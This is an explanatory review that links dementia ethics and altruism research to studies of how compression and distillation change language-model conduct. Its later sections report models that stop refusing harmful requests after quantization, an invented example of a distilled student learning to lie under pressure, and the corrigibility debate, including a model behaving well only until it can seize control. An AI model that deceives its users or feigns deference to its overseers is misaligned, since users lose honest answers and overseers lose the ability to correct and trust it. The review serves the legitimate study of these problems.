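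Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of eating a good meal, from critical interests, which are people's convictions about what makes their lives good. He believed critical interests depend on a sense of one's life as a whole, and that people with severe dementia have lost this sense. Margo could not form new convictions to replace the old ones, so the old ones kept their authority.

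On this view, a person's values can guide others after she can no longer act on them. If a woman gave money to a children's hospital for forty years, her family might reasonably continue the donations. They would be carrying out the good will she once had, but the donations would not show that she still has it.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replied to Dworkin in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that patients can lose their grasp of their lives as a whole and still value things, and that carers should take those values seriously. Valuing something is more than desiring it. Someone who craves cigarettes may be delighted to lose the craving, but a mother who values her children's happiness would think it terrible to stop caring about it. People also believe they can be right or wrong about what they value, and they feel proud or ashamed depending on whether they live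 up to it. Jaworska argued that people can do all this without remembering their life story.

One of her examples is Dr B, a patient whom the psychologist Steven Sabat studied. Dr B had advanced Alzheimer's disease, but he was keen to take part in Sabat's research, which he regarded as an important scientific project. He thought the games at his day centre were only there to fill time. He showed signs of valuing, since he judged the research more worthwhile than games that would have kept him just as busy, and his part in it seemed to matter to his self-respect.

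A harder test would be to ask Dr B how he would feel about losing interest in the research. If he did not mind, that would suggest his interest was a mere desire. But to answer, he would have to imagine his own attitudes changing, which might be too difficult for him, so a failure to answer would not show that he valued nothing.

Dr B's case is better evidence that a patient can still value things than that he can still have a good will. He might have valued the project because it could help other patients, or because it gave him back some standing. He also needed Sabat to provide and organise the project. Jaworska does not regard this help as a problem, since she thinks patients can supply the values while carers work out how to put them into practice. In Aristotle's terms, the patient still has the aim but relies on a carer's practical wisdom to achieve it.

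Gligorov and Langston take a different approach to advance directives, which record people's wishes for future care. They suggest that a doctor could ask whether the patient is still similar enough to the person who wrote the directive, giving particular weight to shared moral beliefs. This could have an awkward result for someone like Margo, because the more of her old moral outlook she kept, the stronger the case would be for following her old instructions, even if she was now enjoying her life.

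### Giving money to a stranger

Economists often measure generosity with the Dictator Game. A player receives some money and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger, who cannot refuse it or pay it back.

*Increased Financial Altruism is Associated with Alzheimer's Disease Neurocognitive Profile* (Weissberger, Samek and colleagues, 2022) used the game with 67 older adults in the United States who did not have dementia and were 69 on average. Each had $10 of real money to divide. After adjustment for age, sex and education, those who gave more tended to do worse on memory and language tests that can detect early Alzheimer's disease. Results on the other tests did not differ significantly, according to a University of Southern California press release, *Willingness to give away money among older adults linked to cognitive profile* (Abrams, 2022).

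A 2023 conference abstract with the same title gives the effect sizes, in standard deviations, as −0.26 for recalling a list of words after a short delay, −0.32 for recalling the list later with hints, −0.32 for recalling a story and −0.27 for naming animals. These links are modest, since even −0.32 leaves roughly 90% of the variation in story recall unexplained.

Bar-Ilan University's *Financial Altruism* adds that everyone who gave away more than half of the money gave away all of it, and that this group generally had the lowest scores. Some may have been very generous, while others may not have cared about $10 or may have misunderstood the task.

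A later study by some of the same researchers found no general link between large gifts and the brain changes typical of early Alzheimer's disease. Fenton, Weissberger and colleagues (2026), in *Brain macrostructure correlates of financial altruism in older adults without dementia*, scanned 101 people who had played the same game. They measured five brain regions, including the hippocampus, and found no significant differences between the 25 people who gave away more than half the money, the 28 who split it equally and the 48 who gave less.

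The researchers then divided the players by household income. Among those with less than $100,000 a year, the people who gave away more than half had a hippocampus about 377 cubic millimetres, or roughly 11%, smaller than the people who gave less than half. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after the main comparison had found nothing, and the paper's income figures imply that only nine players in this group gave away more than half. The result justifies another study, but it isn't evidence that generosity is a symptom.

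Older people often give more even when nothing suggests that they are ill. In *Age-dependent changes in intuitive and deliberative cooperation*, gifts in a version of the game rose by as much as 60% over the adult lifespan. *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015) describes an analysis of 129 experiments in which elderly players most often gave away everything, although only 0.7% of all players were elderly. Two of three later studies found no link with age. In the third, the researchers first encouraged players to feel empathy, and older people then gave more. Duke Han, who led the 2022 study, warns in Abrams's press release that people should not start to see older adults' generosity as bad.

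### Kindness preserved, judgement lost, or both

Poorer judgement could make people give more without making them kinder. *Social preferences and cognitive reflection* found that people who tended to stop and think were more selfish in the standard Dictator Game than people who answered on impulse. If many people's first impulse is to give, and thinking about it holds them back, then someone who becomes less able to think it over will give more. Fenton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their lower-income players. The hippocampus helps people remember times when others did not return a favour and imagine being short of money later.

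Research on empathy suggests that concern for others can also grow. *Medial Temporal Lobe Tau Aggregation Relates to Divergent Cognitive and Emotional Empathy* compared 37 healthy older people with 68 people who had mild symptoms and brain scans showing amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. People who knew the participants rated them on two scales from 7 to 35. The patients scored 5.3 points lower on perspective-taking (seeing things from someone else's point of view) but 3.6 points higher on empathic concern.

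Each comparison held the other score constant, which exaggerated both gaps. The paper's coefficients imply that, without that adjustment, patients scored about 3.2 points lower than healthy people on perspective-taking and about 2.3 points higher on concern. So the adjustment alone doesn't seem to explain their higher concern. Patients with more tau, another Alzheimer's protein, in the entorhinal cortex (a region next to the hippocampus) also had higher concern.

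These results are hard to reconcile with the fall in kindness that relatives reported in the study by Lopes and colleagues. The patients in the tau study were at an early stage, and their raters described only how they were at the time, so idealised memories could not have distorted the comparison. Another difference is that concern is a feeling, whereas the relatives in Brazil may have been thinking of what patients did, and a man might feel more concern for his wife than he used to but do less for her.

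As with emotional contagion, some of this concern may be new. Chow, Veziris and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing empathic concern relates to salience network hyperconnectivity*, followed 86 cognitively healthy older people for an average of 2.4 years. The 23 with amyloid in their brains and the 63 without it started with similar levels of concern, as rated by people who knew them, but concern rose more in the amyloid group. Within that group, it rose more in people who had stronger connections between certain brain regions that help produce emotions.

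In early Alzheimer's disease, concern for others probably holds up or grows while judgement gets worse. But this does not show that concern explains the large gifts. In Sturm and colleagues' Giving Game, people who already had Alzheimer's disease did not give significantly more than healthy people. Kant warned that we can never be sure of the motive behind an act, even our own, and one choice about $10 is weak evidence of motive.

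A better experiment would vary what players knew about the stranger. Each player could divide one sum with a poor stranger, another with a rich stranger and a third with a stranger who had cheated other players. A kind person with good judgement should give most to the poor stranger. If a player gave away all three sums and could not say why one stranger might need the money more, poor judgement would be the better explanation.

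### A definition for people and machines

By a testable definition, a person or machine has good will if recognising that an act would help or harm someone changes what they do, for the sake of the person affected and even to their own disadvantage. In a machine, acting for someone's sake need not imply any feeling. It means the machine responds to the harm itself rather than to something that often accompanies harm, such as an alarming word or a watching supervisor.

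This definition leaves out several abilities that good will needs to do any good. The table gives examples of what can go wrong without them and how someone could check whether the aim is still there.

| Ability | Failure in a person | Failure in a language model | How to test the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing harm | She does not see that her visitor is in pain | It helps a stalker find out a woman's daily routine | Point out the harm |
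| Foreseeing consequences | She gives another resident her heart tablets | It recommends a medicine that is dangerous with one the user already takes | Explain what would happen |
| Resisting manipulation | She sends her savings to a caller posing as her grandson | It believes a user who falsely claims to be a doctor | Reveal the deception |

If the retired nurse takes the tablets back as soon as someone explains the danger, she had the right aim and lacked only foresight. If she understands the danger and still leaves them with him, something is wrong with her aim or with her ability to act on it. Testers would need to check that she has understood, perhaps by asking her to explain in her own words what the tablets could do, because they might otherwise mistake confusion for indifference.

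A person who understands little may still keep this part of good will, the response to a harm that someone has already pointed out. Responding takes less foresight than working out the danger without help, and it doesn't require remembering yesterday. It still takes some understanding, because a person who cannot connect the tablets with the sick man cannot act for his sake.

One objection comes from Aristotle, who thought that practical wisdom included seeing what matters in a particular situation, and that only a good person sees clearly what to aim at. Noticing harm may therefore be partly a matter of caring. A husband who never notices that his wife is upset may have lost the ability to read her face, or he may have stopped looking. If he comforts her when someone tells him, and afterwards asks more often how she is, he has more likely lost the ability. This test is less informative for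 patients with severe memory loss, who may forget to ask.

A change of behaviour after a correction could also be obedience. The nurse might take the tablets back because a doctor told her to, and hand them out again if another visitor told her to. Testers should therefore mix false corrections with true ones. An agent with good will and sound judgement would accept the true ones and question the false ones, but one with good will and poor judgement might accept both. Kant wrote that innocence "is easily seduced", and he thought moral philosophy could help people hold on to what they already know is right. Someone who still wants to help but can no longer tell whom to believe may be tricked into doing great harm.

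## Does good conduct outlast ability when a language model is pruned or quantized?

Good conduct does not reliably outlast ability when a model is pruned or quantized. In one study, pruned models lost their mathematical ability well before they stopped refusing harmful requests, but their ability to follow ordinary instructions usually failed about as fast as refusal did. Some quantized models stop refusing most harmful requests but still write as well as before, while others barely change. The outcome depends on the model, the compression method and how researchers measure conduct.

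### How pruning and quantization alter the weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies incoming signals by its weights and adds up the results. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, write this as y = Wx, where x is the signals, W the weights and y the output. Quantization changes W to W + E, where E is the rounding error, so the output shifts by Ex. Pruning sets some entries of W to zero, so the output loses whatever those entries contributed.

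The effect of a rounding error depends on the size of the input that the weight multiplies. If a weight of 0.43 is rounded to 0.40, the output is off by 0.3 when the input is 10 but by only 0.003 when the input is 0.1. The size of the rounding error also varies. Many methods give each group of weights its own 16 values, spaced evenly between the smallest weight and the largest. In a group that runs from −0.1 to 0.1, those values are about 0.013 apart. Adding a single weight of 1.0 widens the gaps to about 0.073, so the other weights in the group are rounded more coarsely.

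Pruning affects a model unevenly because it removes only selected weights. Wanda measures the strength of each weight's signal on a sample of text and removes the weights with the weakest signals. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used a sample of 128 passages from a general collection of text. A weight that matters only for harmful requests could have a weak signal on such a sample and be removed. They suggest that this is how Wanda can preserve fluent writing but damage conduct, although they did not test the explanation directly.

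An error in the weights changes a model's answer only if it is large enough to put another answer ahead. Wang and Bagci found that a model usually failed first on tasks where the intact model had only narrowly favoured the right answer. The same reasoning may apply to conduct. A model that only slightly favours refusing over helping could switch after slight damage, while one that strongly favours refusing would continue to refuse.

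### Fluent models that stop refusing

Developers often check a quantized model's writing first and test its safety later, if at all. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this practice in 51 versions of six models with roughly one to seven billion weights. Some versions used the formats of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, at 2 to 16 bits per weight. Eleven used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that store weights at 4 bits and use sample text to reduce the resulting error.

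In nine versions, writing quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Quality here is a score for how closely the model's text matches a reference answer in meaning. In a tenth version, Mistral-7B at 2 bits, quality fell by slightly more than 2 points. The table lists all ten.

| Model | Method and bits | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
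|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4 | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4 | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | llama.cpp, 3 | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4 | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4 | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4 | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4 | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4 | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | llama.cpp, 2 | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | llama.cpp, 2 | +2.4 | −12.3 |

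The number of bits does not explain these losses. In the llama.cpp formats, an AI judge found that refusals changed by less than 3 points in every model at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits. With AWQ and GPTQ, also at 4 bits, the largest changes were 57 and 51 points. The losses also depend on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety under AWQ and GPTQ, while Qwen2.5-7B seems to have remained acceptable under both methods.

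Kadadekar also defined the opposite case, in which quality falls by at least 5 points and refusals rise by at least 5, but lists no model version that fits it. That counts against the idea that good conduct is generally sturdier than ability. However, the quality score measures similarity to a reference text, which is a weak measure of ability. Llama-3.2-1B's score rose 8 points after the model lost three-quarters of its precision, more likely because its style changed than because it became more capable. So these results show that a model can stop refusing while still writing fluently, but not that it loses refusal before reasoning.

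Another study found almost no harm from 4-bit storage. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) gave 313 forbidden requests to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using a different quantization method from those Kadadekar tested. None of the six gave a larger share of harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gave harmful answers to 2.2% of the requests at both precisions.

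Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested whether, just before the models began to answer, words for danger and illegality were more prominent internally after harmful requests than after harmless ones that sounded alarming. A score of 1 means this measure distinguishes the two kinds of request perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Quantizing to 4 bits changed the score by less than 0.01 in four models and lowered it from 0.895 to about 0.854 in the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B.

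In the sixth model, which someone had edited to remove its tendency to refuse, the score rose from 0.593 to about 0.679. Prosvirnin and colleagues think rounding may have partly erased that edit. If so, rounding could also erase a small change that developers made to improve a model's conduct.

### Bias, guessing and answers that flip

Rath and Maliakkal measured bias in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini using 12,148 questions that don't give enough information to answer. For example, a model might be told that a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old applied for the same job, then be asked which of them was bad with computers. It can choose the person who fits the stereotype, the other person, or the correct answer, which is that nobody can tell. The table shows how often each model chose the stereotyped answer before and after pruning with Wanda, and how much its perplexity rose. Perplexity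 measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rise means worse language ability.

| Model | Stereotyped answers, unpruned | With 50% of weights removed | With 70% removed | Rise in perplexity at 50% | Rise in perplexity at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 46.5% | 657% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 27.6% | 337% |

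At 50% pruning, Mistral-7B still predicted text almost as well as before, but its stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the pruning method that best preserves language does the most damage to conduct. The opposite happened in their other two models, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini, which became noticeably worse at predicting text at the same level of pruning but no more biased.

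The results at 70% pruning are harder to interpret, because a model that guesses among three answers will choose the stereotype about a third of the time. Gemma-2-9B chose it 33.2% of the time. It chose the answer that nobody could tell 33.7% of the time, down from 92.9% before pruning. This looks more like guessing than prejudice. Mistral-7B at 50% pruning is a better example of real bias, since guessing cannot easily explain why it chose the stereotype 51.9% of the time.

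The same problem affects one of the paper's main findings, that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at 70% pruning. A question counted as biased if the model picked the stereotype in even one of five runs. A model that guessed independently each time, with a one-in-three chance of picking the stereotype, would be counted as biased on about 87% of questions, since 1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87. The five runs were probably not independent, but a good part of the reported figure could still come from guessing.

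Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Rath and Maliakkal cite research by Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right loses 6 of those and gains 5 others, 11 answers have flipped but accuracy has dropped by only one point. Hua and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern with bias. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased, although overall bias scores barely moved, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

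A flipped answer does not by itself show that compression damaged a model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers changed only the layout of the worked examples in a small model's prompt. On 200 mathematics problems, 24.0% of the answers flipped, compared with 28.7% under quantization. Researchers studying conduct would need a similar baseline before blaming compression for every refusal that disappeared.

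In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Junyuan Hong and colleagues found that moderate quantization often preserved a model's trustworthiness better than pruning did. Newer results in *ACE-Compression* (2026) are mostly consistent with this. Ning, Chen and colleagues tested more than 35 versions of six models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and quantization generally preserved reasoning, knowledge, social understanding and role-play better than pruning did. However, 4-bit quantization does not always count as moderate, since Llama-3.2-1B lost many refusals at that level.

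### Refusals that turn into gibberish

A badly damaged model may respond to a harmful request with text that neither refuses nor helps. Elluru and colleagues counted such answers separately in LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images as well as text. They wrote 420 harmful inputs, each with a harmless counterpart. The harmful inputs contained a harmful request in words, a harmful image, or a harmful instruction written inside an image. An AI judge sorted the answers to these inputs into coherent refusals, incoherent output and coherent compliance.

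| Version | Genuine refusals | Incoherent output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% removed | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

As pruning rose from 30% to 50%, compliance fell from 64.4% to 56.1%, but genuine refusals also fell, by almost 10 points, and incoherent answers rose by 18 points. Judged by compliance alone, the heavily pruned model would seem safer than the original.

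Most of the sharp change between 30% and 50% pruning was therefore a loss of coherence. Among coherent answers, the share of refusals fell more steadily, from 39% in the original model to 33% at 30% pruning and 28% at 50%. These figures may miss some of the change, since nobody knows which incoherent answers would otherwise have been refusals. The original model also complied with most of the harmful inputs, so there was not much good conduct for pruning to reduce.

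Elluru and colleagues compared ordinary ability and internal workings in two other models, BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. They compressed only the parts that process images and pass them to the language model. On a test of reading text in pictures, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 45.6% at 4 bits and to 42.0% with half the weights removed.

Internal changes in these models also suggest that pruning and quantization do different kinds of damage. After pruning, the models mostly relied on the same components as before, but the patterns of activity that represented particular features had often changed direction or become weaker. Quantization changed more of the components that the models relied on, especially the minor ones, but the surviving features stayed closer to their original form. These measurements used questions about colour and size, so they do not show what happened to the features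 behind refusal.

### Where good conduct sits in a model

Some research suggests that good conduct depends on a few particular weights, in which case its survival would depend largely on whether a compression method happened to damage them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that models with safety training rely on a tiny share of their weights to produce harmful answers. Without those weights, the models gave far fewer harmful answers but kept most of their other abilities, and could still recognise and explain harm. An earlier study they cite traced the effects of safety training to less than 3% of a model's weights.

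Which weights are pruned can matter a lot. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning about 3% of the weights, carefully chosen, made models safer and kept them useful. Pruning 3% uniformly in a single pass instead cut the usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 and improved safety only modestly.

Elluru and colleagues looked for where refusal is located in LLaVA-v1.6-13B and got a different result. They ran the model on a harmless input, copied the activity of one component at a time into a run on the matching harmful input, and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. The component that connects the image processor to the language model had the largest effect, followed by several in layers 13 to 19. They also tracked the probability of words such as "sorry" from layer to layer. After harmful inputs, this probability was 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% by layer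 37, while after harmless inputs it stayed below 2.5%.

They then pruned half the weights in the 30 components that had seemed most important for refusal, and the model gave genuine refusals to 32.5% of harmful inputs. When they pruned random sets of 30 components instead, the average over ten trials was almost the same, at 32.6%.

If the random sets came from all 81 components, each would have included about 11 of the 30 suspected ones, which would make the comparison less informative. Another trial avoided this problem by pruning only the other 51 components, which reduced genuine refusals from 39.0% to 27.7%. That is a loss of about 0.22 percentage points per component, the same as for the 30 suspected ones. Refusal in this model seems to depend on many components, although part of the loss from pruning the 51 came from incoherent answers, which rose to 12.6%.

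These findings may be compatible, because a small share of the weights can be spread over the whole model. They don't match perfectly, though, because Orgad and colleagues traced refusal to a short run of neighbouring layers in the models they studied. LLaVA refused much less often to begin with, and its safety training may have been too weak to produce such a clear pattern.

Knowing the location has not yet helped anyone predict which compressed models will fail. Kadadekar found that neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this ratio was about the same in the versions that stayed safe and the dangerous ones. The direction of the internal activity associated with refusal also stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ version, including those that had stopped refusing most harmful requests.

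### A fair test of what survives

A fair test would compare the share of good conduct that a compressed model retains with the share of ability it retains, and correct both for chance. For conduct, testers could use pairs of harmful and harmless requests on similar topics. A model that refuses everything, or nothing, cannot tell the two apart. A simple score that gives both of these models zero is

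conduct = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

Dividing the damaged model's score by the intact model's score gives the share of conduct retained.

The ability chosen for comparison should make demands similar to those of refusing harmful requests. For example, testers could instruct the model to decline questions about football and answer questions about cricket. This also requires it to distinguish two kinds of request and decline one, but failure harms nobody. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

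| 100 requests of each kind | Declined by intact model | Declined by damaged model | Answered by damaged model | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Harmless | 10 | 8 | 62 | 30 |
| Football | 95 | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Cricket | 5 | 9 | 61 | 30 |

The intact model's conduct score is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the damaged model's is 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42, so the model retained 53% of its conduct. Its ability score fell from 0.90 to 0.36, so it retained 40% of its ability. Among coherent answers only, it retained 75% of its conduct and 57% of its ability. Conduct survived better than ability on both measures. A careless tester who counted only the harmful requests the model avoided helping with, 90 before the damage and 80 after, would have reported that it kept 89% of its good conduct.

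Testers would need to repeat the comparison at several levels of damage and with different pairs of topics. To check whether the damaged model could still do harm, they could give it harmless tasks that require the same skills as the harmful ones.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. Their safety score is the average of two rates, refusal of unsafe requests and compliance with harmless ones, so a model that answers everything scores 0.5. Before correction for chance, the models appeared to keep 75% to 85% of their safety. The table gives the corrected figures.

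| Model | Safety retained | Instruction following retained | Knowledge retained | Mathematics retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39% | 43% | −5% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37% | 20% | 24% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 29% | 33% | 68% | 6% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 64% | 66% | 9% | 2% |

Safety outlasted mathematics in all four models, as the comparison with dementia would predict. But the mathematics test required an exact final answer, while the safety test required only a stock refusal phrase near the start of the reply. Safety also outlasted knowledge in three models, but two of those, Llama and OLMo, had scored only slightly above chance on knowledge before any damage. In three of the four models, safety and instruction following survived almost equally well, and with only a few hundred test questions, the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. If good intentions were especially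 sturdy, safety should have outlasted instruction following more clearly.

### What scores for refusal, bias and honesty leave out

A single safety score can hide a large change in behaviour. Dhoka and colleagues briefly retrained their pruned models to repair some of the damage. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B had refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones, while one repaired version refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones. The conduct score above, which is the difference between the two rates, fell only from 46 points to 44, even though the repaired model refused about half as many unsafe requests. Researchers should therefore publish both rates as well as any score that combines them.

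Even counting refusals is difficult. Kadadekar measured the refusal rate of one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B by searching for stock phrases and by using an AI judge, and the two results differed by 65 percentage points. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a model that usually told users their request was illegal and then suggested an alternative. A search for refusals at the start of its answers gave a refusal rate of 0%. An automatic grader marked 34.5% of its answers as harmful, but the researchers think it may have mistaken some of these longer, safe answers for harmful ones.

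Even a correct count of refusals would not measure intent. If an agent with good will changes what it does because it recognises harm to someone, then a refusal is evidence of good will only when the harm is the reason for it. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program is reacting to the word "kill". A model may also recognise danger without acting on it. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' study, Qwen3-1.7B distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well internally, but gave harmful answers to 20% of the harmful ones. If such a model stops refusing after compression, it may have lost the link between recognising harm and refusing, without acquiring any wish to harm.

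Bias scores have a similar weakness. If a model can no longer say that a question is unanswerable, it will guess, and some of its guesses will match stereotypes. Those guesses are harmful if an employer relies on the model, but they show poor judgement more than unfairness. A model that answered "nobody can tell" to every question would get a perfect score, even if it treated people unfairly when it did have information about them.

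Tests of honesty often measure knowledge. TruthfulQA, which Ning and colleagues and Kadadekar both used, asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A compressed model that gives a false answer may have lost the true one, which would make it mistaken rather than dishonest. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) examines whether quantized models answer honestly under different styles of prompt, which bears more directly on honesty. To show dishonesty, a researcher would need evidence that the model still had the right answer available and gave a false one anyway.

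Ning and colleagues also gave models personality questionnaires, and compression tended to raise their scores for the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. More random answers could explain this. Suppose an intact model gives the lowest rating, 1 out of 5, to the statement "I tend to exploit others". If compression makes its answers more random, its average rating will drift towards 3, and it will look more callous without any change in how it treats people. The higher scores may therefore not reflect a change like the one that families describe in frontotemporal dementia.

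A more direct test of intent than any of these scores is to tell the compressed model about the harm, mix in some false warnings, and see whether its answer changes.

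## Does a small model inherit the character of the large model that taught it?

A small model can inherit part of its teacher's character, even from training data that seem unrelated to it, but it does not reliably inherit good conduct. Distilled reasoning models often become better at mathematics and worse at refusing harmful requests, probably because their developers chose examples that taught reasoning and left out safety. When the examples include safe conduct, a small model can learn it well.

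### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. In the standard form of distillation, developers give the teacher and the student the same prompt, compare the two sets of probabilities, and adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. They repeat this for many prompts. The usual measure of the gap on a single prompt, x, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

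D(x) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an output y, and Σ means adding up over all possible outputs. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they differ more. Developers train the student to reduce the loss, which is the average of D(x) over the training prompts. If they can see only the teacher's text, and not its probabilities, they train the student to make that text more likely, which on average has the same aim. Distillation is more like upbringing than illness because the student learns from examples.

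Suppose a user asks a model whether it checked a calculation. It did not, and admitting this will anger the user. The teacher admits it 96% of the time and lies 4% of the time. A student with the same percentages has a divergence of 0, while one that lies 96% of the time has a divergence of 0.96 × ln(24) + 0.04 × ln(1/24), or about 2.92.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only 1 training prompt in 1,000 tests honesty under pressure, and that the student has spare capacity for just one improvement. It can learn to be honest under pressure or become slightly better at everything else.

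| What the student learns | Loss on each of 999 ordinary prompts | Loss on the honesty prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 0.200 | 2.92 | 0.2027 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0.200 | 0 | 0.1998 |
| Slightly better ordinary answers | 0.196 | 2.92 | 0.1987 |

Training would favour the ordinary answers, because that gives the lowest average loss. The resulting student would lie almost every time honesty was difficult, yet have a lower loss than the honest student.

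*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that something similar happens in practice. Rare behaviours get less supervision, and a student with limited capacity may favour the patterns that dominate its training data. But in three students with 120 to 760 million weights, a small, targeted repair improved scores for ethics by 5% to 9% and for truthfulness by 2% to 5%, while their ability to predict text got worse by at most 1.6%. This suggests that capacity is not always the obstacle, since these students evidently could behave somewhat better than distillation had taught them to.

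The loss also measures only what the training prompts bring out. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" because a student can match its teacher on the outputs that developers compare but differ elsewhere. He cites tests of distilled coding models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62%, which did not show up in accuracy scores.

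Context compression, which compresses a model's input rather than the model itself, is an example of training that leaves refusal out. An encoder turns a prompt into a compact numerical form, and a language model answers from that. Nguyen and Lin (2026) point out in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* that training an encoder only to reconstruct meaning does not reward it for preserving the features of a prompt that trigger refusal. One version of Mistral-7B refused 62.8% of harmful prompts in their ordinary form but only 10.9% in compressed form.

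### Why a disposition might be easy to pass on

The worked example treats honesty under pressure as a separate skill, which may be wrong. Suppose the teacher's honesty also affects its answers to 300 of the 1,000 prompts, because it admits when it is unsure and corrects its earlier mistakes. If a student without this habit has 0.05 more loss on each of those prompts, its average loss rises by 0.015. That is about five times the increase from failing the one difficult prompt, so training would push the student much more strongly toward the habit.

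One general habit could also take less capacity than 300 separate rules, and it might guide the student in situations that its training rarely covered. This depends on whether everyday honesty and honesty under pressure are the same habit, and in people they often are not. An accountant may correct a wrong date but lie about a mistake that could get him fired.

The large model's bad habits could pass to the small one in the same way. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation passes on a disproportionate share of the teacher's errors, and that the imbalance grows as training relies more on the teacher.

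### Would an approximate copy still accept correction?

Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether corrigibility, a system's willingness to help its overseers correct it, would survive repeated copying. The question matters for Paul Christiano's scheme of iterated distillation and amplification, which *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* summarises as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

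Here A[n] is the current model, H is the person who works with copies of it, and Distil trains the faster model that replaces it.

In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Christiano writes that if an agent inherits a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion may persist or grow in its successors. He thinks corrigibility can help prevent this. For example, an office assistant might be supposed to report any payment above £100 but have learned the limit as £1,000. If it simply acts on its own version of the rule, it will teach its successor the wrong limit, whereas a corrigible assistant will check the limit because it knows its employer would want the successor to have the right one.

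Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction. A roughly corrigible system should become more corrigible over time, as a ball on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. On this view, small losses in distillation do little harm. Only an abrupt change would push a system out of the basin, for example if it began behaving well only while it waited for a chance to seize control. Christiano has also asked how much larger a model would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as doing its job. If it would only have to be slightly larger, even a small student model could have enough capacity to do both.

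Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea of corrigibility to AI research, is much less hopeful. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he writes that he cannot see any concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts work together. He agrees that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than all of human values, but he thinks a model would struggle to learn that core from examples labelled by people, because deference is unnatural for a capable mind.

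Yudkowsky also thinks that exact imitation is harder than superior ability. In a passage copied into the notes of a reader, Eli, he says it would be harder to build a Go program whose play scholars could not tell from the master Shuusaku's than one that could beat him. His view implies that a student model could learn to sound deferential on familiar prompts without becoming deferential, and that the imitation might fail in unfamiliar situations.

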